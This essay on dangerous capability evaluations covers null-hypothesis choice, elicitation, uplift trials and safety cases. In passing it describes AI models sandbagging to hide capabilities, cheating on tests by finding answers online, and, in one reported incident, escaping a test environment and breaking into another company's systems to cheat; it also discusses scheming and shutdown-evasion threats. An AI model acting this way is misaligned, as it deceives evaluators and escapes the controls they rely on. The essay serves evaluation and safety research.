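# Choosing the Null Hypothesis in Dangerous Capability Evaluations

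## What a failed capability test can and cannot mean

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before they release a new one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's technical report on its member companies' practices, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own.

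Governments also test models, the US through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain through its AI Security Institute. As of March 2026, the US center was assessing cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that have both peaceful and hostile uses, according to the NIST briefing *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Much of this government testing depends on the companies' consent. The US framework for testing models' hacking ability is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the British institute's role as contributing expertise, not mandating requirements. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get those two companies'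 new models to test. That same month, leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, according to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Testers who can do less with a model learn less from its failures.

Decisions about safeguards and release depend on the results of capability tests. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the abuse of a capability, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks require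 a stated set of safeguards or security measures for a model that reaches a threshold. Others call for a second assessment, with the safeguards in place, before the company decides whether it can responsibly release the model.

Evaluators cannot stage the real harm, so they measure performance on a proxy task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, instead of whether it helps the amateur build a bioweapon. Evaluators then use the score to infer whether the model has reached the capability threshold.

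Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out a cyberattack without human help. Its testers build a closed network of mock office computers. The model has to get into one machine from outside, find a password there, use it to reach another machine, and copy a file from that second machine. It tries ten times and never gets the file. What can the company conclude?

### Why success and failure are not mirror images

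If the model had copied the file even once, that would nearly settle whether it could. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on ability, since the model can do at least this much. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which models reached the right answer by cheating, for instance by finding the solutions to hacking challenges in online blogs. A single success would therefore be enough only once the testers had read the record of that attempt and ruled out cheating.

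Ten failures, by contrast, are a null result, a test in which the model did not show the capability. To get from there to a conclusion about the model, the company needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. The model failed all ten attempts.
2. If the model had the capability, it would have succeeded at least once.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the capability.

The argument is valid and nobody disputes the first premise, so its soundness depends on the second. The ten failures do not support that premise. The testers have to support it with what they know about the test.

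Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance, so a failed test sets no upper bound on its ability. They claim that a failure alone is not *strong* evidence that a capability is absent, which leaves room for weaker evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test in the same way. If that would almost never happen, ten failures are substantial evidence that the model lacks the capability.

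A failed attempt may also include a success that the score doesn't reflect. Suppose the model breaks into the first machine on its seventh try, through a flaw the testers didn't know about, and then runs out of time. It still scores zero, even though it has demonstrated something worrying. Kirgis and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for not relying on pass or fail alone.

### Five explanations of a null result

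The obvious explanation is that the model lacks the ability. No single check proves this, and it becomes more likely mainly as other explanations become less likely, but testers can look for direct signs. They can split the attack into steps and test each one separately, with generous hints. If the model cannot log in to the second machine even when given the password and the name of the right tool, its failure at the whole attack is no surprise. The Frontier Model Forum's "bottleneck assessment" works on a similar principle. Experts identify a skill whose absence keeps would-be attackers from succeeding, such as laboratory technique for a novice trying to make a pathogen, and testers find out whether the model can supply it.

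A model may also fail because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the best out of it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main elicitation techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or break up a task, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and a scaffold, which is a program that guides the model through repeated steps. *Limitations*, a section of the textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses GPT-4 to show how ambiguous a negative result is. GPT-4 at first seemed unable to play Minecraft, but played it effectively with the right scaffold. Testers can check for weak elicitation by keeping the task fixed and varying the help. If the model copies the file once it has a better scaffold or more time, weak elicitation explains the first ten failures.

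That check has two complications. First, testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later report may end up measuring their own tuning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping the two sets of tasks separate. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. Second, giving models generous help can be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models internet access in a cyber test, to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a few runs the models acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. The precaution is sensible, but where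 it leaves a model with fewer tools than a real attacker would give it, a failure is somewhat weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to hide its capabilities. More time and better tools may not help, because the model could underperform with those too. Testers can instead present the same steps as a harmless repair job and compare the scores, or briefly train the model on worked solutions and see whether its scores rise more than so little training could explain. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these checks.

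The task itself may also be faulty or ill-chosen. For example, the password in the first machine may not open the second, or the scoring program may check the wrong folder for the file. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, that led to a 16% underestimate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The copy of the model can also be defective, because providers may serve versions of the same model that differ noticeably in ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others. The best general check is a positive control, a model that the testers already know has the capability. If it fails too, the fault probably lies in the test. Where no such model exists, a human expert can attempt the task. However, a positive control that succeeds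 does not rule out weak elicitation of the tested model, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

An ill-chosen task can work as designed, but success or failure at it is weak evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, reports two conflicting biology results. People without expertise who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. A company would report a null result if it ran only the laboratory trial and a success if it ran only the writing task. More attempts at either task would not settle which one bears on the threshold, so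 testers need experts who can identify which steps actually hold attackers back.

The last possible explanation for a failed test is chance. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time, yet it is not safe, because an attacker can keep trying. Running more attempts reduces this risk of error, but testers do not always run enough. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi examined published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power (the probability of detecting a capability that is there) to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

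In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise testers to deal with faults in the test environment first, since these can distort every other measurement. Much of that work is reading logs. Repeated "command not found" errors suggest a missing tool, while a model that has every tool but keeps misunderstanding the network seems more likely to lack the skill.

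### What a model can do and what it would do

A model may fail a capability test because it refuses the task, a form of weak elicitation that is easy to mistake for inability. Dubois and colleagues describe a test on Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, each of which they ran ten times. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read a sample of the transcripts, they found that the model had declined to perform key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of the refusals, because models refuse in many different ways. A marking program that records only whether the model solved the challenge scores a refusal the same as a failed attempt.

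The refusals show the model's propensity (how it tends to behave), not its capability (what it can do). The company in the invented case wants to know what the model could do for someone who has found a way around its refusals, or who has stolen the model and trained them away. A refusal during the test doesn't answer that question, so it is the same kind of problem as weak elicitation. The remedy is to test a version of the model without the safeguards.

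A single incident can reveal both capability and propensity. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in one of its internal cyber tests had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident showed that the models could break in, and that they would do so even though the operators had intended nothing of the kind. A model can have either the capability or the propensity without the other, since an obedient model may help a criminal do great damage and an unruly one may be too weak to do any.

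### The null hypothesis and the two kinds of error

If the company still has doubts after making its checks, it needs a default for how to treat the model. Statisticians call this default the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. In a drug trial, it is usually the claim that the drug has no effect.

The null hypothesis in a capability test can be that the model lacks the capability (an absence default) or that the model has it (a presence default). Under an absence default, testers have to show that the capability is present, and under a presence default, they have to rule it out. The phrase "null result" can mislead, because under a presence default ten failures count *against* the null hypothesis. Testers do not always say which default they are using. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes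 some of them as using an absence default in practice, since people take the model to be safe if the team finds no evidence of danger.

A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. In a capability test, wrongly concluding that a model lacks a capability is a type II error if the null hypothesis is that the model lacks it, but a type I error if the null is that the model has it.

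| The mistake | Absence default | Presence default |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed capability:** treating a model as lacking a capability that it has | Type II error | Type I error |
| **False alarm:** treating a model as having a capability that it lacks | Type I error | Type II error |

Two people who both warn against "type II errors" may therefore be worried about opposite mistakes. "Missed capability" and "false alarm" keep their meanings whichever null hypothesis is chosen. In the invented case, a missed capability means the company releases, without extra safeguards, a model that can break into networks. A false alarm means it restricts a model that can't, and people with good uses for the model lose out.

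The swap also changes which errors testers guard against most. By convention, researchers set a strict limit on type I errors and accept a higher rate of type II errors. Testers who bring this habit from other sciences will guard mainly against false alarms if their null hypothesis is that the capability is absent, and mainly against missed capabilities if it is that the capability is present. They may not notice that they have made this choice.

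There are three main views on what the company should do. One is that it should treat the model as lacking the capability until a test demonstrates it. Another is that it should treat the model as having the capability until tests rule it out. The third is that the default should depend on how bad each error would be and how strong the particular test is.

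## The case for assuming a capability absent until it is shown

Under an absence default, anyone who thinks that the model with ten failures could carry out the attack has to produce a success. Researchers in most sciences already work this way. Someone who claims that a drug lowers blood pressure has to show that it does, and nobody expects a sceptic to show that it does nothing. The rule makes sense because there is no limit to the effects one could assert. Nobody has proved that a spreadsheet program can't help a novice make a pathogen, but no regulator tests for this because nobody has given a reason to suspect it. Supporters of the absence default want to treat AI models the same way, suspecting a capability only when there is evidence for it.

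People act on this view more often than they defend it in print, and the proposal to put the burden of proof on developers was partly a reaction to that practice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends something close to part of the view. It urges researchers to spend less time proving that current models are safe and more time working out how to tell whether future models are dangerous. But METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, which someone who strictly assumed a capability absent until shown would not ask for.

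More often, people adopt this default implicitly when they read statistics. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists public studies of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Many of the results are "not significant", and some of the studies had only eight or ten people in each condition. A company that is reassured by such a result is assuming the capability is absent until it is shown.

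A good reply to the spreadsheet argument is that suspicion of current models starts from evidence. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A company that says its model is safe to release is also making an assertion. If whoever asserts something must show it, the company must show that the model is safe, so the rule alone doesn't settle who carries the burden.

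### A default that no test could overturn

Holders of the absence default also have a complaint about the alternative:

1. Under a presence default, a model counts as dangerous until tests rule the danger out.
2. No finite number of tests can rule a capability out, since one more prompt or tool might always reveal it.
3. Therefore, under a presence default, every model counts as dangerous for ever.

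If this is right, a default of presence gives weak and strong models the same verdict, and there is no point in testing them. One commenter thought the most obvious reading of the burden-of-proof proposal was a ban on all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like.

The argument is flawed because "rule out" changes meaning between the premises. Premise 2 is true if ruling out a capability means proving its absence beyond any possible doubt, but premise 1 doesn't need anything so strong. Supporters of a presence default can ask for evidence that meets a stated standard, and testers can rule capabilities out in that sense. For example, a model that cannot follow a simple laboratory protocol, even with generous help, has failed at something any competent laboratory assistant could do. So the objection defeats a presence default only where nobody has said what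 evidence would overturn it.

That is still a problem, because a standard that exists on paper can be out of reach in practice. METR reports that the laboratory trial described below cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it ran. If only such a trial could overturn the default, the evidence would always be about last year's model. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies can run on every release. It limits this proposal to releases that companies can at least partly reverse, and to cases where the danger between trials is tolerable.

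### What false alarms cost

Most of the help a model could give an attacker would also be useful to people with good reasons to ask for it. A model that helps a novice rescue a failing cell culture can also help a vaccine researcher, and one that finds a way into a network can show the network's defenders what to repair. If a company restricts such a model before anyone has shown that attackers would gain from it, biologists and defenders lose help they would have used, and the restriction may not hinder attackers. METR counts refusals to answer scientific questions among the drawbacks of safeguards, and expects this drawback to grow as models become more useful to science.

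The burden-of-proof proposal took drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model. One commenter agreed that companies should carry the burden but objected to the comparison, arguing that the FDA had often got the balance wrong and kept out medicines that were comparatively safe and highly effective. The commenter also worried about evaluators' reputation, and wanted them to seem cautious but open to evidence. Evaluators who repeatedly raise the alarm over harmless models will be taken less seriously when they find a dangerous one.

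In the same discussion, another participant replied that the FDA also gets blamed for the opposite mistake, as when critics said it had approved an Alzheimer's drug too quickly. If a regulator loses public trust this way, people may doubt its later approvals too. Credibility is therefore a reason to avoid both errors, and it favours assuming a capability absent only if false alarms are much more common than missed capabilities.

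A better reply to the argument from false alarms is that the harm they do depends on how the company restricts a model it treats as dangerous. The argument is strong against blunt restrictions, such as withholding the model altogether, because users lose a great deal. It is fairly weak against a filter that blocks only a narrow class of questions, since that may affect users little. METR argues that companies which deploy filters early can use customers' complaints to reduce wrongful refusals. Filters also take months to build, so a company that waits for a demonstration of danger may have no filter ready when danger is shown.

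### Passing a test also takes an assumption

Holders of the absence default can point out that a pass needs an extra premise just as a failure does. Suppose a model contains a look-up table, a stored list that pairs every question in the test with a correct answer, and nothing else. It gets full marks. Asked anything that is not on the list, it has no answer at all. To get from the score to the ability, testers need an argument like this:

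1. The model passed the test.
2. If the model lacked the capability, it would have failed.
3. Therefore, the model has the capability.

The look-up table makes the second premise false. No real model is a pure look-up table, but a model that was trained on the test questions, or found the answers online, can also score well without having the capability being tested. Those who assume a capability absent by default conclude that an alarming score deserves as much scrutiny as a reassuring one, and that a high mark on a biology quiz does not show that a model can help anyone make a pathogen.

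The conclusion is fair, but one premise is easier to check than the other. Testers can expose a look-up table by writing new questions, since it will fail all of them. That may not expose sandbagging, because the model may fail the new questions too. The example is a reason to distrust passes on old or public tests, but not to treat passes and failures alike.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

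In biology, a good answer from a model also does not show that a person could use it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Someone who assumes a capability is absent until it is shown would ask whether users with that guidance could do the work.

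Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. It was an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already have. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those blocks cannot explain the result. Participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant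 ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured out tiny volumes of liquid (micropipetting), kept human cells alive through three transfers (cell culture), assembled two specified pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produced a virus, and measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

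| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
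| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

(Hong and colleagues give the differences, the ratios and the rates for the core sequence and cell culture; the other rates follow from these by arithmetic.)

Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. But among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the model users did significantly better at cell culture (79.7% versus 62.5%).

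The trial supports the absence default mainly because the effect was smaller than people had expected. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The models' high scores on biology questions had made a large effect seem likely, but the trial did not find one. METR reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Someone who had treated the high scores as proof of danger would have raised a false alarm, at least about novices using these models.

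### What the trial could not exclude

The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. For the core tasks it runs from a reduction by three quarters to an increase of 2.62 times. In absolute terms, the trial cannot rule out that models added almost seven percentage points to a success rate of 6.6%, which would roughly double the number of novices who succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. They had planned for much higher success rates, but the tasks were harder than their own estimates and pilot tests had suggested.

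The rest of the data weakly suggests a benefit. Model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the team that ran the trial, also describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

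How reassuring this is depends on how large an effect would be worrying, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding before the study begins. They measure uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it. They suggest picking the smallest ratio that would matter for safety, such as five, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They want this much power because they think a missed capability is worse than a false alarm. A nonsignificant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and a small enough study will nearly always produce one. They therefore recommend following such a result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data confine the effect to a range that everyone agreed beforehand was tolerable.

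Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, not to establish how large it could be. Still, its upper limit of 2.62 is well below five, so the trial is decent evidence that these models did not give novices a fivefold uplift on these tasks. Anyone defending the absence default would do better to cite this finding than the headline result. Whether a doubling is tolerable depends on how many people would try.

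Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone, alongside people alone and people with the model. Hong and colleagues left out the model-alone condition, which matters because users may not get the best out of a model. In a study of computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. In the laboratory trial, too, 40% of model users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to ask about. More skilful users might have gained more.

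The most damaging reply to the trial is that the models it tested are out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from the cloning task. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 finished the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. In their last attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Much of the failure therefore came before the manual work, at a stage where a model should be able to help, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make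 several of the mistakes. The trial remains good evidence about mid-2025 models but is poor evidence about the models that companies are releasing now.

### What would change a holder's mind

The obvious test for novices in biology is to repeat the trial with current models and more participants. METR gives a 15-percentage-point uplift as an example of a result that the first trial would help people interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

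Such a result would overturn the verdict on a model but not the default, which assumes a capability absent only until a test shows it. Abandoning the default itself would require evidence that null results are generally unreliable. Evaluators could look for such evidence by retesting models that had not shown the capability, using better tools, further training or more skilful users. If they regularly found it, a null result would be a bad reason to treat the next model as harmless. The argument from false alarms could also weaken. If safeguards became so precise that biologists and security defenders hardly noticed them, treating a capable-looking model as dangerous would do very little harm, and supporters of the default would have much less reason to wait for proof.

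## The case for assuming a capability present until it is ruled out

Under a presence default, the company with ten failed attempts still has to argue that its model could not carry out the network attack.

This default is part of a broader proposal that developers should have to show their models are safe, rather than evaluators having to show they are dangerous. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) placed the burden of proof on developers, both at release and for as long as the technology operates. *Taking control* (2023) objected that company policies built on dangerous capability evaluations reverse this burden, because they let development continue until the danger is present. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed version of the proposal, in which regulators name categories of risk and set a ceiling for each, and developers present evidence that they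 stay below it. Its illustrative ceiling for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000.

A developer could meet that demand in several ways, such as by showing that its safeguards work. The simplest is to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

The main reason to assume a capability is present is that missing one can do irreversible harm. A company that wrongly restricts a model can lift the restriction later, but nobody can undo an epidemic that a wrongly released model helped someone start. If the company has also published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot recall the model.

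Other dangerous industries already work this way. Wasil and colleagues point out that a US reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The comparison with AI is limited because engineers already know that a reactor core holds enough radioactive material to do great harm, while whether a model is dangerous is still in dispute. Wasil and colleagues also treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said of the Challenger disaster that earlier flights surviving the same seal damage did not guarantee that the next one would. That is a good reason to distrust a run of uneventful tests, at least for models that somebody already has grounds to suspect.

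Developers also know things that outsiders can't easily find out. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, its conclusions depended on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. If evaluators had to prove danger, they would have to discover such things for themselves. But developers can also leave out unfavorable information. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore pairs the developer's responsibility with a call for governments to build the capacity to check what developers claim.

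Third, a presence default gives companies a reason to test carefully. Suppose that one company runs a single careless test and another spends months trying to get its model to produce the attack. If neither finds anything, an absence default lets both release their models, even though the careless company spent less on testing and was less likely to find a dangerous capability. Under a presence default, the careless company's model would still be presumed dangerous, because its test rules nothing out.

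A company that has to rule out a capability still has an incentive to choose tasks that its model will fail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the ways an argument for safety could go wrong, and suggests that outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

### How to argue that a capability is absent

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI institute, wrote about safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

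Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare the possible arguments to reasons for thinking that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail, or may be honest. An *inability argument* is like pointing out that the robber is an infant. It aims to show that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every safeguard. For a single kind of harm, it runs roughly as follows:

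1. Nobody could use the model to cause this harm unless the model had a certain skill.
2. If the model had that skill, it would pass this test.
3. The model fails the test.
4. Therefore, nobody could use the model to cause this harm.

Most of the work goes into supporting the first two premises.

To support the first premise, a developer begins by mapping the threats. In the template of Goemans and colleagues, a threat consists of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person with some technical background but no expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They advise starting with the "easiest" threats, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. CSIS adds that a skill matters only if it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. The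 map cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of. The template leaves these to monitoring after release, so even a successful inability argument covers only known kinds of attack.

The developer then looks for a skill that each threat requires and picks a task that stands in for it. For the infrastructure attack, the template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The template sets the danger level at the point where the model enables a non-expert to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers therefore have to know how well non-experts and apprentices perform without the model.

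The second premise depends on elicitation, and how much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Modest prompting may be enough to represent an unsophisticated attacker. For a well-resourced attacker, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to use the best available tools and scaffolds, and to train the model further on worked examples, until more effort brings little improvement.

Finally, the developer adds a safety margin, because a model that barely fails today may pass next month with a better scaffold or after learning missing steps from conversations with experts. Clymer and colleagues recommend also testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model can do only a much easier version, the difference in difficulty is the margin.

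METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took this approach to two threats: models that speed up AI research more than tenfold, and models that acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the trend on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might already have been using similar models internally for some time. The worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what either threat required.

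The argument was careful, but its upper end was a judgment, based partly on the observation that models did worse in messy real settings than on tests. METR also warned that a breakthrough in algorithms could break the trend, and its projection covered only six months.

### An easy test and a hard one

How much a failed test shows depends on which task the testers choose. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model could carry out the attack on the mock office, and it can choose between two tests. In the easy test, the model gets a machine's address and password and has to log in and list the files. Any model that could carry out the attack could do this. In the hard test, the model has an hour to find an unknown flaw in a widely used, well-defended program. Few expert attackers could do that, and the attack on the office doesn't require it.

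Suppose a model with the capability would pass an easy test 99% of the time and a hard one 20%. A model without it would pass the easy test 70% of the time and the hard one 1%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar pair of tests.

| Result | Chance if the model has the capability | Chance if it lacks it | Probability that it has the capability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
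| Fails the easy test | 1% | 30% | 3% |
| Passes the easy test | 99% | 70% | 59% |
| Fails the hard test | 80% | 99% | 45% |
| Passes the hard test | 20% | 1% | 95% |

Failing the easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, because a capable model would almost never fail it. Failing the hard test is very weak evidence of this, because most capable models would fail it too. Passing the easy test is little evidence that a model is dangerous, since many harmless models can log in to a machine.

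Ruling out a capability therefore requires a rule-out test, which measures a skill so necessary to the danger that failing is evidence that the danger is absent. Testers are often drawn instead to skills that would be frightening but aren't necessary to the danger. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, gives the example of a model that guesses someone's password just by looking at them. A model that can't do this may still be dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same conclusion mathematically, concluding that a test's worth depends on how well it discriminates between the two hypotheses, not on how often attacks succeed in it.

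The 3% in the table assumes that the test works. If there is a one in five chance that a fault would make any model fail, failing the easy test still leaves a 32% probability that the model has the capability. When a model fails at something as simple as listing files, a broken tool is a very plausible explanation, so easy tests need a positive control more than their simplicity suggests.

### The assumptions a developer must declare

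In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind such arguments and defend them to outside experts, and that development should stop if the defence is inadequate. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions, and they think each is easier to defend when the threat is human misuse than when it is a model acting on its own.

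| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps defensible, if testers can find every route that attackers could | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people do not |
| A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail at the real one | Potentially defensible, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear how to defend, since a model may get round the skill being tested |
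| The testers drew out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps defensible, if testers have better access than attackers | Currently unclear how to defend |

The two columns differ because the testers have different opponents. When the threat is misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training or by training the model for the dangerous task. In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if attackers steal the weights or the company publishes them. When the threat is the model acting on its own, the testers have to get close to the true limit of its ability.

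Companies also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind this use. Three repeat those in the table, applied to future threats and to precursors, which are lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous one. The other four are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous skill, that they appear early enough to give warning, that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, and that the evaluators' forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think only the tracking looks feasible. The early-warning assumption seems the hardest to defend. If a single improvement in training produces both the precursor and the dangerous skill, the precursor appears too late to give warning. Nobody can currently predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

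Some developers already declare assumptions voluntarily. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers increased METR's confidence in the measured capabilities. However, developers need further evidence to justify the assumptions they declare on a checklist.

A published case shows how hard it can be to justify ruling out a capability. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument, as described in *Lessons from External Review of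 DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

They used two accidents to argue against the claim that stealth is necessary. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release. In both cases, a single change that nobody was trying to hide got past ordinary controls and caused the damage.

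The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. And because both incidents were accidents, they do not show that a model could plan such a change without anyone noticing beforehand. Still, CrowdStrike is a counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, which Google DeepMind had supported with little more than an analogy to human employees. If a model does not need that skill to cause severe harm, failing a test of it does not rule out the harm.

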